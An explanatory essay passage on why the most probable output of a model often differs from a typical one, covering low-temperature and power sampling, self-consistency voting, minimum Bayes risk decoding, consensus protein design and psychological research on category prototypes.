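Lowering the temperature removes most of these errors without searching for the mode. Suppose each word has 20 equally common misspellings, each with a probability of 0.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of misspelling a word falls from 10% to 0.06%, and 94% of stories have no errors. If each word had only one possible misspelling, the chance would fall only to 1.2%, and 29% of stories would have no errors. If most writers misspelled a word in the same way, even the mode would contain that misspelling.

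### Chess players who blunder differently

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can play better chess than anyone it learned from. They trained small language models (50 million parameters) on written records of games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below a certain level. Each model learned to predict the next character of the record, without a board or the rules. The result of each game was its only information about which moves were good.

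A perfect imitator sampled at a temperature of 1 can't do better on average than its best teacher. If every teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the imitator's probability for each move is the average of the teachers' probabilities. Its expected result is therefore the average of their expected results, which can't exceed the best one.

A low temperature works more like a vote among the teachers. Suppose every teacher finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of 20 bad moves at random. Each bad move then has a probability of only 3%, so greedy decoding always selects the best move.

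This also works if the teachers have different strengths. Suppose one always finds the best of 20 moves in the opening and plays at random in the endgame, and another does the reverse. In both phases, the best move has an average probability of 52.5% and every other move has 2.5%. Greedy decoding therefore always picks the best move in both phases, although neither teacher does.

Zhang and colleagues rated their models by having each play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This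 fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think these players' moves were too similar. In positions common enough to compare, their moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. But they could vary less because the players agree on good moves or because they share the same mistakes. The two models that did surpass their players also reached only about 1500, so a small model that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much better than that.

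The researchers describe the effect as removing errors. They found no evidence that a low temperature produces solutions that human experts couldn't have found.

### Proteins built by majority

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and different species have different versions of the same protein. To design a consensus protein, researchers line up thousands of these versions and take the most common amino acid at each position. If the positions were independent, the consensus sequence would be the most probable one in the family.

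*Consensus sequence design as a general strategy* (2019) tested consensus design on six protein families. Each designed sequence matched the closest natural sequence in its collection at only 63% to 80% of positions. All six proteins folded properly. Four were more stable than the most stable natural version the researchers found in the literature, and the other two had roughly average or somewhat higher stability. The largest gain in stability over the natural average was 8.3 kilocalories per mole, for the enzyme adenylate kinase. At room temperature, this makes the ratio of folded to unfolded molecules about a million times higher.

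A likely reason is that natural selection only requires a protein to be stable enough. Each natural version can therefore contain some slightly harmful amino acids, often at different positions from those in other versions, and taking the most common amino acid at each position removes many of them. But in earlier experiments that changed one amino acid at a time to the most common one, only about half of the changes increased stability, though only about 1 in 1,000 random mutations do.

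The consensus proteins functioned less reliably. One, an SH3 domain, bound its target about 5,000 times more weakly than a well-studied human version. All three consensus enzymes worked, but at 20 °C they were slower than natural versions from organisms that live at moderate temperatures.

The proteins also had an unusually high share of electrically charged amino acids, on average 2.1 standard deviations above the natural mean. At positions that vary a lot between species, charged amino acids are often only slightly more probable than the alternatives, but choosing the most probable option every time produces an extreme total, as it does with a biased coin.

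Positions in a protein aren't independent, so the consensus need not be the most probable sequence as a whole. Sternke, Tripp and Barrick (2025), in *Protein stability is determined by single-site bias rather than pairwise covariance*, fitted a model that also takes pairs of positions into account:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<k}J_{ik}(a_i,a_k)\Bigr)$$

Here h scores each amino acid at its position and J scores each pair. The researchers searched for sequences with the highest total score, which are the most probable under this model, and for sequences that score highest on h alone. They made several of each for the homeodomain, a DNA-binding part of many proteins.

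| Homeodomain | Average stability, kilocalories per mole |
|---|---|
| Natural versions | 3.9 |
| Highest total score (main group) | 8.2 |
| Consensus-like | 10.5 |
| Highest score on h alone | 14.0 |

The sequences that were most probable overall were more stable than natural ones, but less stable than those chosen position by position. The search for the highest total score produced two distinct groups of sequences, and three of the four proteins from the second group didn't dissolve well enough to test.

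Pairs may matter more for an enzyme's activity. The consensus adenylate kinase completed about one reaction per second, while the two other designs completed 68 and 244. But one of those two was designed without the pair scores, so this comparison doesn't show that pairs caused the faster rates.

Sternke and colleagues also discuss another team's earlier experiment on a different protein family, the WW domains. That team made artificial sequences that kept the natural frequencies of amino acids at each position, instead of always using the most common one. None of the 43 sequences folded. When the sequences also preserved the relationships between positions, 12 of 43 folded. The first 43 were typical sequences from a model that ignores those relationships, whereas the most probable sequences from such a model folded in all six families of the 2019 study. This comparison is only suggestive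 because it is across different families.

### Sharpening whole texts

Low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. A power distribution instead sharpens the probabilities of whole texts:

$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) points out that people often think low-temperature sampling is the same as sampling from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to a power and renormalizes. The two methods can favor different outputs. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each of them a or b, and gives "ab" a probability of 0.44, "ba" and "bb" 0.28 each, and "aa" zero. The first token is then a with probability 0.44 and b with probability 0.56. Low-temperature sampling raises these token probabilities to a power, so b becomes even more likely to come first. With an exponent of 2,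 the chance that a comes first falls to about 0.38. Squaring the probabilities of the whole outputs instead raises it to about 0.55, because "ab" is the most probable output.

A temperature of 1/2 squares and rescales the first-token probabilities, so the probability of *a* is only 0.1936/(0.1936 + 0.3136) = 38.2%. The power distribution with α = 2 instead squares the probabilities of the three whole texts.

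| Text | Model | Temperature 1/2 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 44% | 38.2% | 55.3% |
| ba | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |
| bb | 28% | 30.9% | 22.4% |

The low temperature actually made the most probable text rarer. In general, let y be the rest of the text after a first token t. Before rescaling, the two methods give t the weights

$$w_{\text{temp}}(t)=p(t)^\alpha,\qquad w_{\text{power}}(t)=\sum_y p(t,y)^\alpha=p(t)^\alpha\sum_y p(y\mid t)^\alpha$$

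The last sum is 1 if the token has only one possible continuation, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. In the example it is 1 for a and 1/2 for b. The power distribution therefore favours tokens that lead to a few very probable texts. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a wrong step can be probable itself but lead only to improbable solutions.

### Drawing from the power distribution

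Computing the power distribution directly would require a sum over every possible text. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953, avoids the sum because it only compares two texts at a time. It starts with some text x, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on, which gives a new text x′. It then replaces x with x′ with probability

$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

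and otherwise keeps x. Here q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The q terms correct for the fact that some texts come up as proposals more often than others. After enough repetitions, the current text is a sample from the power distribution.

If the proposals come from the model at a temperature of 1, the fraction simplifies to (p(x′)/p(x))^(α−1). In the two-token example, suppose each proposal rewrites the whole text. With α = 2, the algorithm always accepts a move from "ba" to "ab", but it accepts the reverse move only 0.28/0.44 = 64% of the time. Once "ab" has a probability of 55.3% and "ba" has 22.4%, the moves balance:

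$$0.553\times0.28\times0.64\ \approx\ 0.224\times0.44\ \approx\ 0.098$$

So the probabilities no longer change.

Long texts could need an enormous number of repetitions. Karan and Du therefore generate the text in blocks of 192 tokens and try ten rewrites after each block, with proposals sampled at a temperature of 1/α. On math problems, this generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as usual.

### How well power sampling works

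Karan and Du compared four ways of getting answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that hadn't yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on MATH500 (500 contest problems), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
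| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on math problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained over plain sampling on MATH500. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, power sampling solved ten more than low-temperature sampling did.

The results were less consistent for general requests, such as recommendations and movie reviews, where another language model scored the responses. A low temperature lowered the general model Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 5.3, while power sampling raised it to 8.6. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored slightly higher with a low temperature than with power sampling.

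Accuracy on MATH500 was highest at α = 4 and changed little for α above 2. As α grows without limit, the sampler accepts only rewrites that make the text more probable. Karan and Du were not trying to maximise probability, and they don't expect this limit to be best for reasoning.

An exact draw from the power distribution could also bring back empty answers. For the headline about the Thai bombing, α = 4 would make the empty translation about 860 times as probable as the best twelve-token one, up from about 5 times. Yet power sampling's math solutions averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for plain sampling. This is probably because proposals at a temperature of 1/4 almost never end the text immediately, so the sampler is rarely offered an empty answer. Like beam search, power sampling may work partly because it doesn't fully reach its target.

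### Scattered errors and concentrated answers

Whether sharpening helps depends on how many different outputs share the good and the bad probability. Suppose good outputs have a total probability of c, divided equally among G of them, and M bad outputs share the rest equally. In the power distribution, the odds of a good output are

$$\frac{G\,(c/G)^\alpha}{M\,((1-c)/M)^\alpha}=\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{M}{G}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

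For α above 1, these odds are better than the original c/(1 − c) exactly when each good output is more probable than each bad one, that is, when c/G is greater than (1 − c)/M. This is the reverse of the condition for contaminated data.

| Good samples before sharpening | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Good samples at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 1,000 | 99.997% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3% |
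| 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1% |

In the first row, sharpening takes a model from usually wrong to nearly always right, but in the last row it makes a model that was nearly always right far less accurate. Open-ended writing, where empty modes are common, can resemble the last row.

The most common amino acids in a set of working proteins may also not work well together. *Protein engineering*, a review of the field, describes a consensus version of the enzyme RNase H, built from the most common amino acid at each position in a set of natural sequences. It had low stability because the natural sequences were too diverse. Using a less diverse set solved the problem.

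For math problems, the count also depends on whether two differently worded solutions with the same final answer are one output or two.

### Reinforcement learning as sharpening

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes solutions to many problems, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model new abilities or mainly sharpens the distribution it already had. Karan and Du found some evidence of sharpening. The trained model's solutions were heavily concentrated among those to which the original model assigned the highest probability, even more so than solutions from power sampling.

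Sharpening should help when a model has one attempt at each problem, but can hurt when the model has many. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and sharpening changes these rates to 100% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 32.5% to 50%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the sharpened model solves only the first.

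Earlier studies that Karan and Du cite found that original models overtook trained ones when both had many attempts. In Karan and Du's test on MATH500, the trained model also gained less and less from extra attempts. Power sampling did better than the trained model whenever there was more than one attempt. With many attempts it matched the original model, so it hadn't eliminated the rarer correct solutions.

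These experiments used only three models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and one method of reinforcement learning on one collection of math problems. The training didn't always work well either. It lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score on HumanEval from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised it to 73.2%. Reinforcement learning can also help when a wrong solution is more probable than the correct one, because a checker can reward the correct solution whenever it comes up. A power distribution can't help in that case, since raising both probabilities to a power only widens the gap between them.

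## Does the answer depend on what counts as one output?

The most probable output depends on what counts as one output and, for continuous data, on which numbers describe it. For the coin that favours heads, the most probable sequence of 16 tosses is all heads, but the most probable number of heads is 12. Similar choices affect which image has the highest density and which answer a language model gives to a math problem.

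### One journey, three modes

Suppose the time x that a 10-kilometre journey takes varies from day to day, and the logarithm of x follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mode of log x is μ, which corresponds to a time of exp(μ). But the density of x itself is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{x\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ln x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor 1/x is there because a fixed step in log x covers more minutes when x is large, which spreads the same probability more thinly. To find the mode, set the derivative of the log-density to zero:

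$$-\frac1x-\frac{\ln x-\mu}{\sigma^2x}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\exp(\mu-\sigma^2)$$

With exp(μ) = 30 minutes and σ = 0.5, the most probable journey depends on what one records:

| Recorded quantity | Its mode | Corresponding time |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 23.4 minutes | 23.4 minutes |
| Logarithm of the time in minutes | 3.40 | 30.0 minutes |
| Average speed | 15.6 km/h | 38.5 minutes |

All three rows describe the same journeys. Switching from minutes to hours wouldn't matter, because it stretches the whole scale equally, but switching from time to speed stretches some parts more than others. The probability of a range stays the same. About 29% of journeys take between 20 and 30 minutes, and those same journeys have an average speed between 20 and 30 km/h. The median journey takes 30 minutes in every row.

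### Pixel values are a choice too

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a reversible change of description, f, can rank points by density in almost any order, by changing just one of the numbers that describe each point. Like an image generator, f stretches and squeezes space, which lowers the density where it stretches and raises it where it squeezes. One can also choose f so that every point has the same density, in which case there is no single mode and every point counts as typical. Even if f must leave the overall distribution unchanged, such as a standard Gaussian, in two or more dimensions one can still choose an f that swaps the densities of any two given points.

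These functions are contrived, but an ordinary change of description can also greatly change relative densities. Image files usually store brightness as roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. Suppose a dark picture has a stored value of 0.2 everywhere and a light one has 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. Describing both by light intensity instead multiplies the dark picture's density relative to the light one's by 4^1.2, or about 5.3, for each stored number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the total factor is about 10^2,200. In the Glow model, the densities of house numbers and photographs differed by a factor of only 10^994.

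The high density of blank and cartoon-like pictures therefore depends partly on describing pictures by their pixel values. A different description could change the density ranking, but the model would still generate each kind of picture as often as before.

Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1/1001³, but its densities imply 1/1001.) People would notice the white pixels, but a density test flags only the grey ones, because the near-black pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much volume as the white ones, which gives both the same density.

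A change of coordinates multiplies all probability densities at a given point by the same factor, so the ratio of two densities at that point stays the same. For example, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) determines how confident a perfect classifier is that image x belongs to class c. The image it most confidently classifies as a face is therefore the same in any coordinates, although the most probable face image depends on the coordinates used.

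### One meaning, many wordings

Texts have probabilities instead of densities, so giving each text a new label doesn't change which output is most probable, but grouping texts differently can. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different wordings of one meaning share its probability. In one example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put most of the probability on "bathtub", which has the right meaning but isn't an option, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

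Their correction divides each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid\text{question})}{P(y\mid\text{neutral prompt})}$$

For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", and the correction reversed the order. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

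The improvements don't prove that competing wordings caused the errors. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing cause and effect in one set of questions, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option. This removes the competition, so plain probability should do better. It did for four of the eight model sizes, but did worse for three and equally well for one. The reversed questions were also less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

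A more direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all wordings of each answer, but this requires a complete list of them. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, instead work out when the missing wordings can't change which answer is most probable. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 55% and "puddle" has 35%. Even if the remaining 10% consisted entirely of other words for a puddle, the total for that answer would be only 45%.

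Showing the options in the prompt largely solved the problem. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of answers from models trained to follow instructions. But some models without that training became less accurate when the prompt included the options, so putting more probability on the listed answers isn't enough to make the right one score highest.

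### Many derivations of one answer

A reasoning model's output contains both a derivation and a final answer. Suppose answer A has one derivation with a probability of 0.10, answer B has 30 derivations with a probability of 0.02 each, and 300 other answers have one derivation each with a probability of 0.001. The most probable full output gives A, but the most probable answer is B, because its marginal probability, summed over all its derivations, is 0.60, compared with 0.10 for A.

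| Distribution | A | B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Whole transcripts sharpened, α = 2 | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Whole transcripts sharpened, α = 4 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| Answers sharpened, α = 2 | 3% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Answers sharpened, α = 4 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Sharpening whole transcripts, as power sampling does, eventually selects A, while sharpening the answers selects B.

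One can find the most probable answer without listing every derivation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample many transcripts, discard the derivations and return the most common final answer:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a)$$

The share of samples that end in a given answer estimates that answer's marginal probability, so the vote estimates the mode of the answer distribution. In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding did not subtract the last 15 miles and gave the distance between the stops as 40 miles. Two samples reached the correct answer of 25 miles by different calculations. A search for the most probable transcript would treat them as separate candidates, but the vote counts both toward the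 same answer.

With 40 samples, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school math problems. Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the probability of its whole transcript, which gave only 59.9%. Probable transcripts are already sampled more often, so this weighting counts their probability twice. This is roughly the same as summing squared transcript probabilities, as in a power distribution with α = 2.

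### What a vote can't fix

The number of samples needed depends on the margin γ between the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote among K independent samples returns the most probable answer with probability at least

$$1-(|\mathcal A|-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. In the example with A and B, γ is 0.5 and there are 302 answers, so 100 samples guarantee B at least 99.8% of the time. With a margin of 0.05, the same guarantee would take 10,000. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that in the worst case the number really does have to grow in proportion to 1/γ².

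The most probable answer can be wrong. If 30% of samples are correct and 40% share the same mistake, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost never is. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call the resulting limit on accuracy the "modal ceiling", which is the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. They find that votes usually settle within a few dozen samples. More samples still make a correct answer more likely to appear at least once, but this only helps if there is some way to recognise it.

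Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another, and reasoning makes them more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose from 30% to 49% with reasoning. This probability rose in all ten comparisons.

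However, the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so this could matter on fewer problems. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples eliminated about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tested seven ways to weight the votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote.

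### Sharpening the answers

A vote needs answers that match exactly, which rarely happens with computer programs. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, propose a method that doesn't need matching answers. They argue that power sampling sharpens the wrong distribution, because it makes different derivations of the same answer compete. Their target is a power distribution over answers:

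$$p_K(a)\propto m(a)^K,\qquad m(a)=\sum_z \pi(z)\,\pi(a\mid z)$$

Here z is a derivation, π gives the model's probabilities, and m(a) is the marginal probability of answer a. If K is a whole number, m(a)^K is the probability that K independent runs all give the answer a. The target is therefore the distribution of answers among sets of K runs that all agree.

Waiting for K runs to write identical programs would take far too long. Arzhantsev and colleagues instead generate K derivations and write one answer that follows all of them. At each step, they multiply each possible token's probabilities after the different derivations, then rescale the products to sum to 1. Suppose a token has a probability of 60% after one derivation and 90% after another, and its only alternative has 40% and 10%. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, which rescale to 93% and 7%. The full method uses several groups of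 derivations and gives more weight to the groups that make the answer so far more probable.

This is an approximation because, like low-temperature sampling, it ignores how well the text could continue after each token. A correction that needs more compute made little difference. In 62 programming problems, the methods with and without the correction both produced a usable program. The two programs were identical in 41 of these problems, and in the rest they differed only in details such as variable names or how they expressed the same logic.

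The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved with outputs of up to 8,192 tokens. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are programming tests.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Power sampling | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Vote among 32 samples | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening, 8 groups of 4 derivations | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |

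(Another table in the paper lists 64.8 for power sampling on MATH-500.) Marginal sharpening almost matched voting in mathematics, where a checker can recognise equivalent answers, and did better in programming. It solved only about four more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems than power sampling. With shorter limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, power sampling did slightly better on LiveCodeBench.

The near-tie with voting also depends on the length limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8% on MATH-500 with marginal sharpening and 93.2% with voting. With a limit of 2,048, it scored 52.8% with marginal sharpening and 60.2% with voting.

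The difference in speed is much clearer. With Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, marginal sharpening took 45 seconds to 3 minutes per problem, depending on the length limit, while power sampling took 9 to 115 minutes. Marginal sharpening was therefore 12 to 38 times faster. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of the same text, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length.

Summing over derivations doesn't remove all competition between wordings. Two programs that differ only in a variable name still count as separate answers, each with its own m(a). The method avoids matching finished programs, but its target still depends on treating each exact string as one answer.

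### The most central sample

Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It draws samples y₁ to y_N and picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to them:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y'\in\mathcal C}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(y',y_i)$$

The candidates 𝒞 may be the same samples or a separate set. G measures similarity, for example as the share of words two texts have in common.

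Suppose we sample ten translations and choose the one with the highest average similarity to all ten, including itself. Two are empty, and the other eight are all different but have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. An empty translation has a similarity of 1 to the two empty ones and 0 to the rest, so its average is 0.2. Each of the others has an average of (1 + 7 × 0.5)/10 = 0.45, so one of them is chosen. If only identical texts counted as similar, an empty translation would be chosen, because its average would still be 0.2 and the others would each average 0.1.

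*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) points out that minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding becomes a search for the mode if it counts outputs as similar only when they match exactly. If it compares only the final answers, it is equivalent to self-consistency, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also derives this equivalence. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 in the same way, and adds a reward model to the similarity measure so that quality counts as well as agreement.

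Bertsch and colleagues tested the method on news summaries. With word overlap as the similarity measure, it scored 46.9 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, compared with 44.0 for greedy decoding and 43.2 for beam search with a beam width of five. The method also beat both with other similarity measures. For Romanian-to-English translation, the gain over beam search was much smaller (33.6 BLEU compared with 33.1).

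The choice of candidates also matters. An earlier study that used the same summarisation model and one of the same similarity measures found the method worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think they got better results because they drew the candidates separately at a low temperature.

### Central in what sense?

A central sample is closer than the mode to what the model usually produces, but only by the chosen measure of similarity. In the journey time example, the best single guess depends on how error is measured. The mean, 34 minutes, has the smallest average squared error, and the median, 30 minutes, has the smallest average absolute error. If only an almost exact guess counts, the mode, 23.4 minutes, is best.

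Some similarity measures still select the mode even though they give credit for partial matches. If we compare sequences from the biased coin toss by toss, the most central sequence is all heads, which agrees with an average sample on 75% of tosses. Comparing only the number of heads instead selects a sequence with about 75% heads, as in a typical sample.

The most central output can also be unusual. Suppose 60% of a model's film reviews are favourable, nearly all the rest are unfavourable, and one in a thousand is mixed. Two reviews have a similarity of 0.8 if their verdicts match and 0.2 if they are opposite. A favourable review then has an average similarity of about 0.56. If a mixed review has a similarity of 0.6 to all the others, it has the highest average and is therefore the most central.

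Flaws in the measure carry over to the output. Bertsch and colleagues cite studies in which selecting translations by BLEU favoured short sentences. Selecting them by COMET, a neural network that scores translations, led to more mistakes in names and numbers, because COMET is not very sensitive to them. In another study, people preferred translations produced with settings other than those that scored highest on the similarity measure.

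## Do people represent a category by its average, its ideal or a caricature?

People use all three, depending on what they know about the category, which other categories they compare it with and what they are trying to do. An average, or central tendency, has the values most common among the category's members. An ideal has the values that would best serve the category's purpose. A caricature exaggerates whatever sets the category apart from others.

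Much of the evidence comes from psychologists asking people to rate how good an example of a category something is, such as a robin as an example of a bird. They call the rating the robin's typicality. This everyday sense of the word is unrelated to the typical set. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reviews evidence that typicality also affects how people think. For example, people confirm faster that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and they are more willing to assume that all birds share a new property if they learn that a typical bird has it than if they learn that an atypical one does.

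### The average of things one has seen

In *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas* (1968), Posner and Keele taught people to sort patterns of nine dots. They made each category by randomly moving the dots of one pattern, the prototype, to produce distorted versions. Earlier studies had found that people can learn such categories without seeing the prototype, according to the paper's abstract. When Posner and Keele tested the prototype itself, people sorted it about as accurately as the distortions they had memorised, and more accurately than new distortions.

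The prototype is like the centre of a Gaussian, which has the highest density but looks unlike the samples. A pattern of nine dots has 18 coordinates. If each coordinate moved by an independent amount drawn from the same bell curve, a distortion would usually lie about 4.2 standard deviations from the prototype, and only about 3 in a billion would lie within one. People therefore found familiar a pattern that sampling would almost never have shown them.

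Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for a similar effect in everyday categories. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, 20 each from furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' scores. In a made-up example, if 12 vehicles had wheels, 8 had an engine and only one had a sail, a vehicle with all three would score 12 + 8 + 1 = 21.

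These scores correlated strongly with typicality ratings from an earlier study, from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. For pictures of more specific categories, the correlations ranged from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars.

None of the six broad categories had more than one attribute shared by all 20 of its items. But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, compared with two for the five least typical. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure all vehicles have something in common because they think of the best examples.

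The scores measure what is common among kinds of things, so a kind people see every day counts no more than a rare one. They also can't show that shared attributes cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore invented categories of letter strings, in which they could control how many letters the strings shared. When a string shared more letters with the rest of its category, people learned it more easily, identified it faster and rated it as more typical.

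### Two meanings of a good example

Rosch and Mervis also predicted that typical members would have little in common with other categories. They asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item. The more typical an item was of its category, the more that category dominated the answers, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.83.

This combines two quantities that don't always agree. One is p(x|c), the probability of an item within the category, which is higher when the item has attributes that many vehicles share. The other is p(c|x), or cue validity, which is how strongly an attribute indicates a vehicle rather than something else. If 15 vehicles and 5 other things have wheels, wheels have a cue validity of 75%. Rosch and Mervis expected the two to agree in natural categories, because people tend to form categories that are easy to tell apart. When they disagree, as with men's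 heights, the most recognisable member is more extreme than the most common one.

### Prototype effects without a prototype

None of these results proves that people store an average. According to exemplar models, which Medin and Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Nosofsky later developed, people store the individual examples and compare each new item with all of them. A common version of the total similarity between an item x and a category c is

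$$S(x,c)=\sum_{y\in c}e^{-\lambda\,d(x,y)},\qquad P(c\mid x)=\frac{S(x,c)}{\sum_{c'}S(x,c')}$$

Here y is a stored example, d is its distance from x, and λ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The second formula gives the probability that a person puts x in category c.

Suppose someone has studied four patterns, one unit north, south, east and west of a prototype they never saw. A new pattern lies one unit north-east of the prototype.

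| Test pattern | Similarity, λ = 1 | Similarity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pattern | 1.62 | 2.35 |
| Unseen prototype | 1.47 | 2.43 |
| New pattern | 1.25 | 2.16 |

At λ = 1, the prototype does almost as well as a studied pattern and better than the new one, which is roughly what Posner and Keele found. The prototype isn't stored, but it is fairly close to all four stored patterns. At λ = 0.5, where memories are less precise, the prototype does best. In a 1970 follow-up, Posner and Keele found that people forgot the studied patterns faster than the prototype over a week, as we would expect if memories become less precise over time.

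Both kinds of model predict an advantage for the average, so researchers need other evidence to tell the models apart, such as how people respond to extreme items.

### Categories with a purpose

Barsalou (1985) compared common categories, like fruit, with goal-derived ones, like clothes to wear in the snow. People rated how good an example each item was, how similar it was to other members, how often it came up as a member and how well it served a goal connected with the category. According to Lynch and colleagues' summary, similarity to other members was the strongest predictor of how good an example an item was in common categories, but it had no effect in goal-derived ones, where closeness to an ideal mattered instead. A down jacket is the best example of clothing for snow because it is extremely warm, even though it isn't the most average item.

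An ideal can even lie outside the category's actual range. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ad Hoc Categories* gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, whose ideal is zero calories. Few foods meet this ideal, but people can still judge every food by how close it comes. They could not arrive at the ideal just by averaging the foods they had seen.

Barsalou found that ideals had some influence in common categories too. Later studies found that ideals can matter more than the average in these categories, at least for people with experience. Lynch and colleagues describe research by Atran, who showed 104 pictures of Central American birds to Itzaj Maya in Guatemala and students in Michigan. For both groups, small perching birds were the most similar to other birds. The students also chose these as the truest birds, but the Itzaj chose turkeys and their relatives, explaining that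 the wild turkey is beautiful and has tasty meat.

### What makes a good tree

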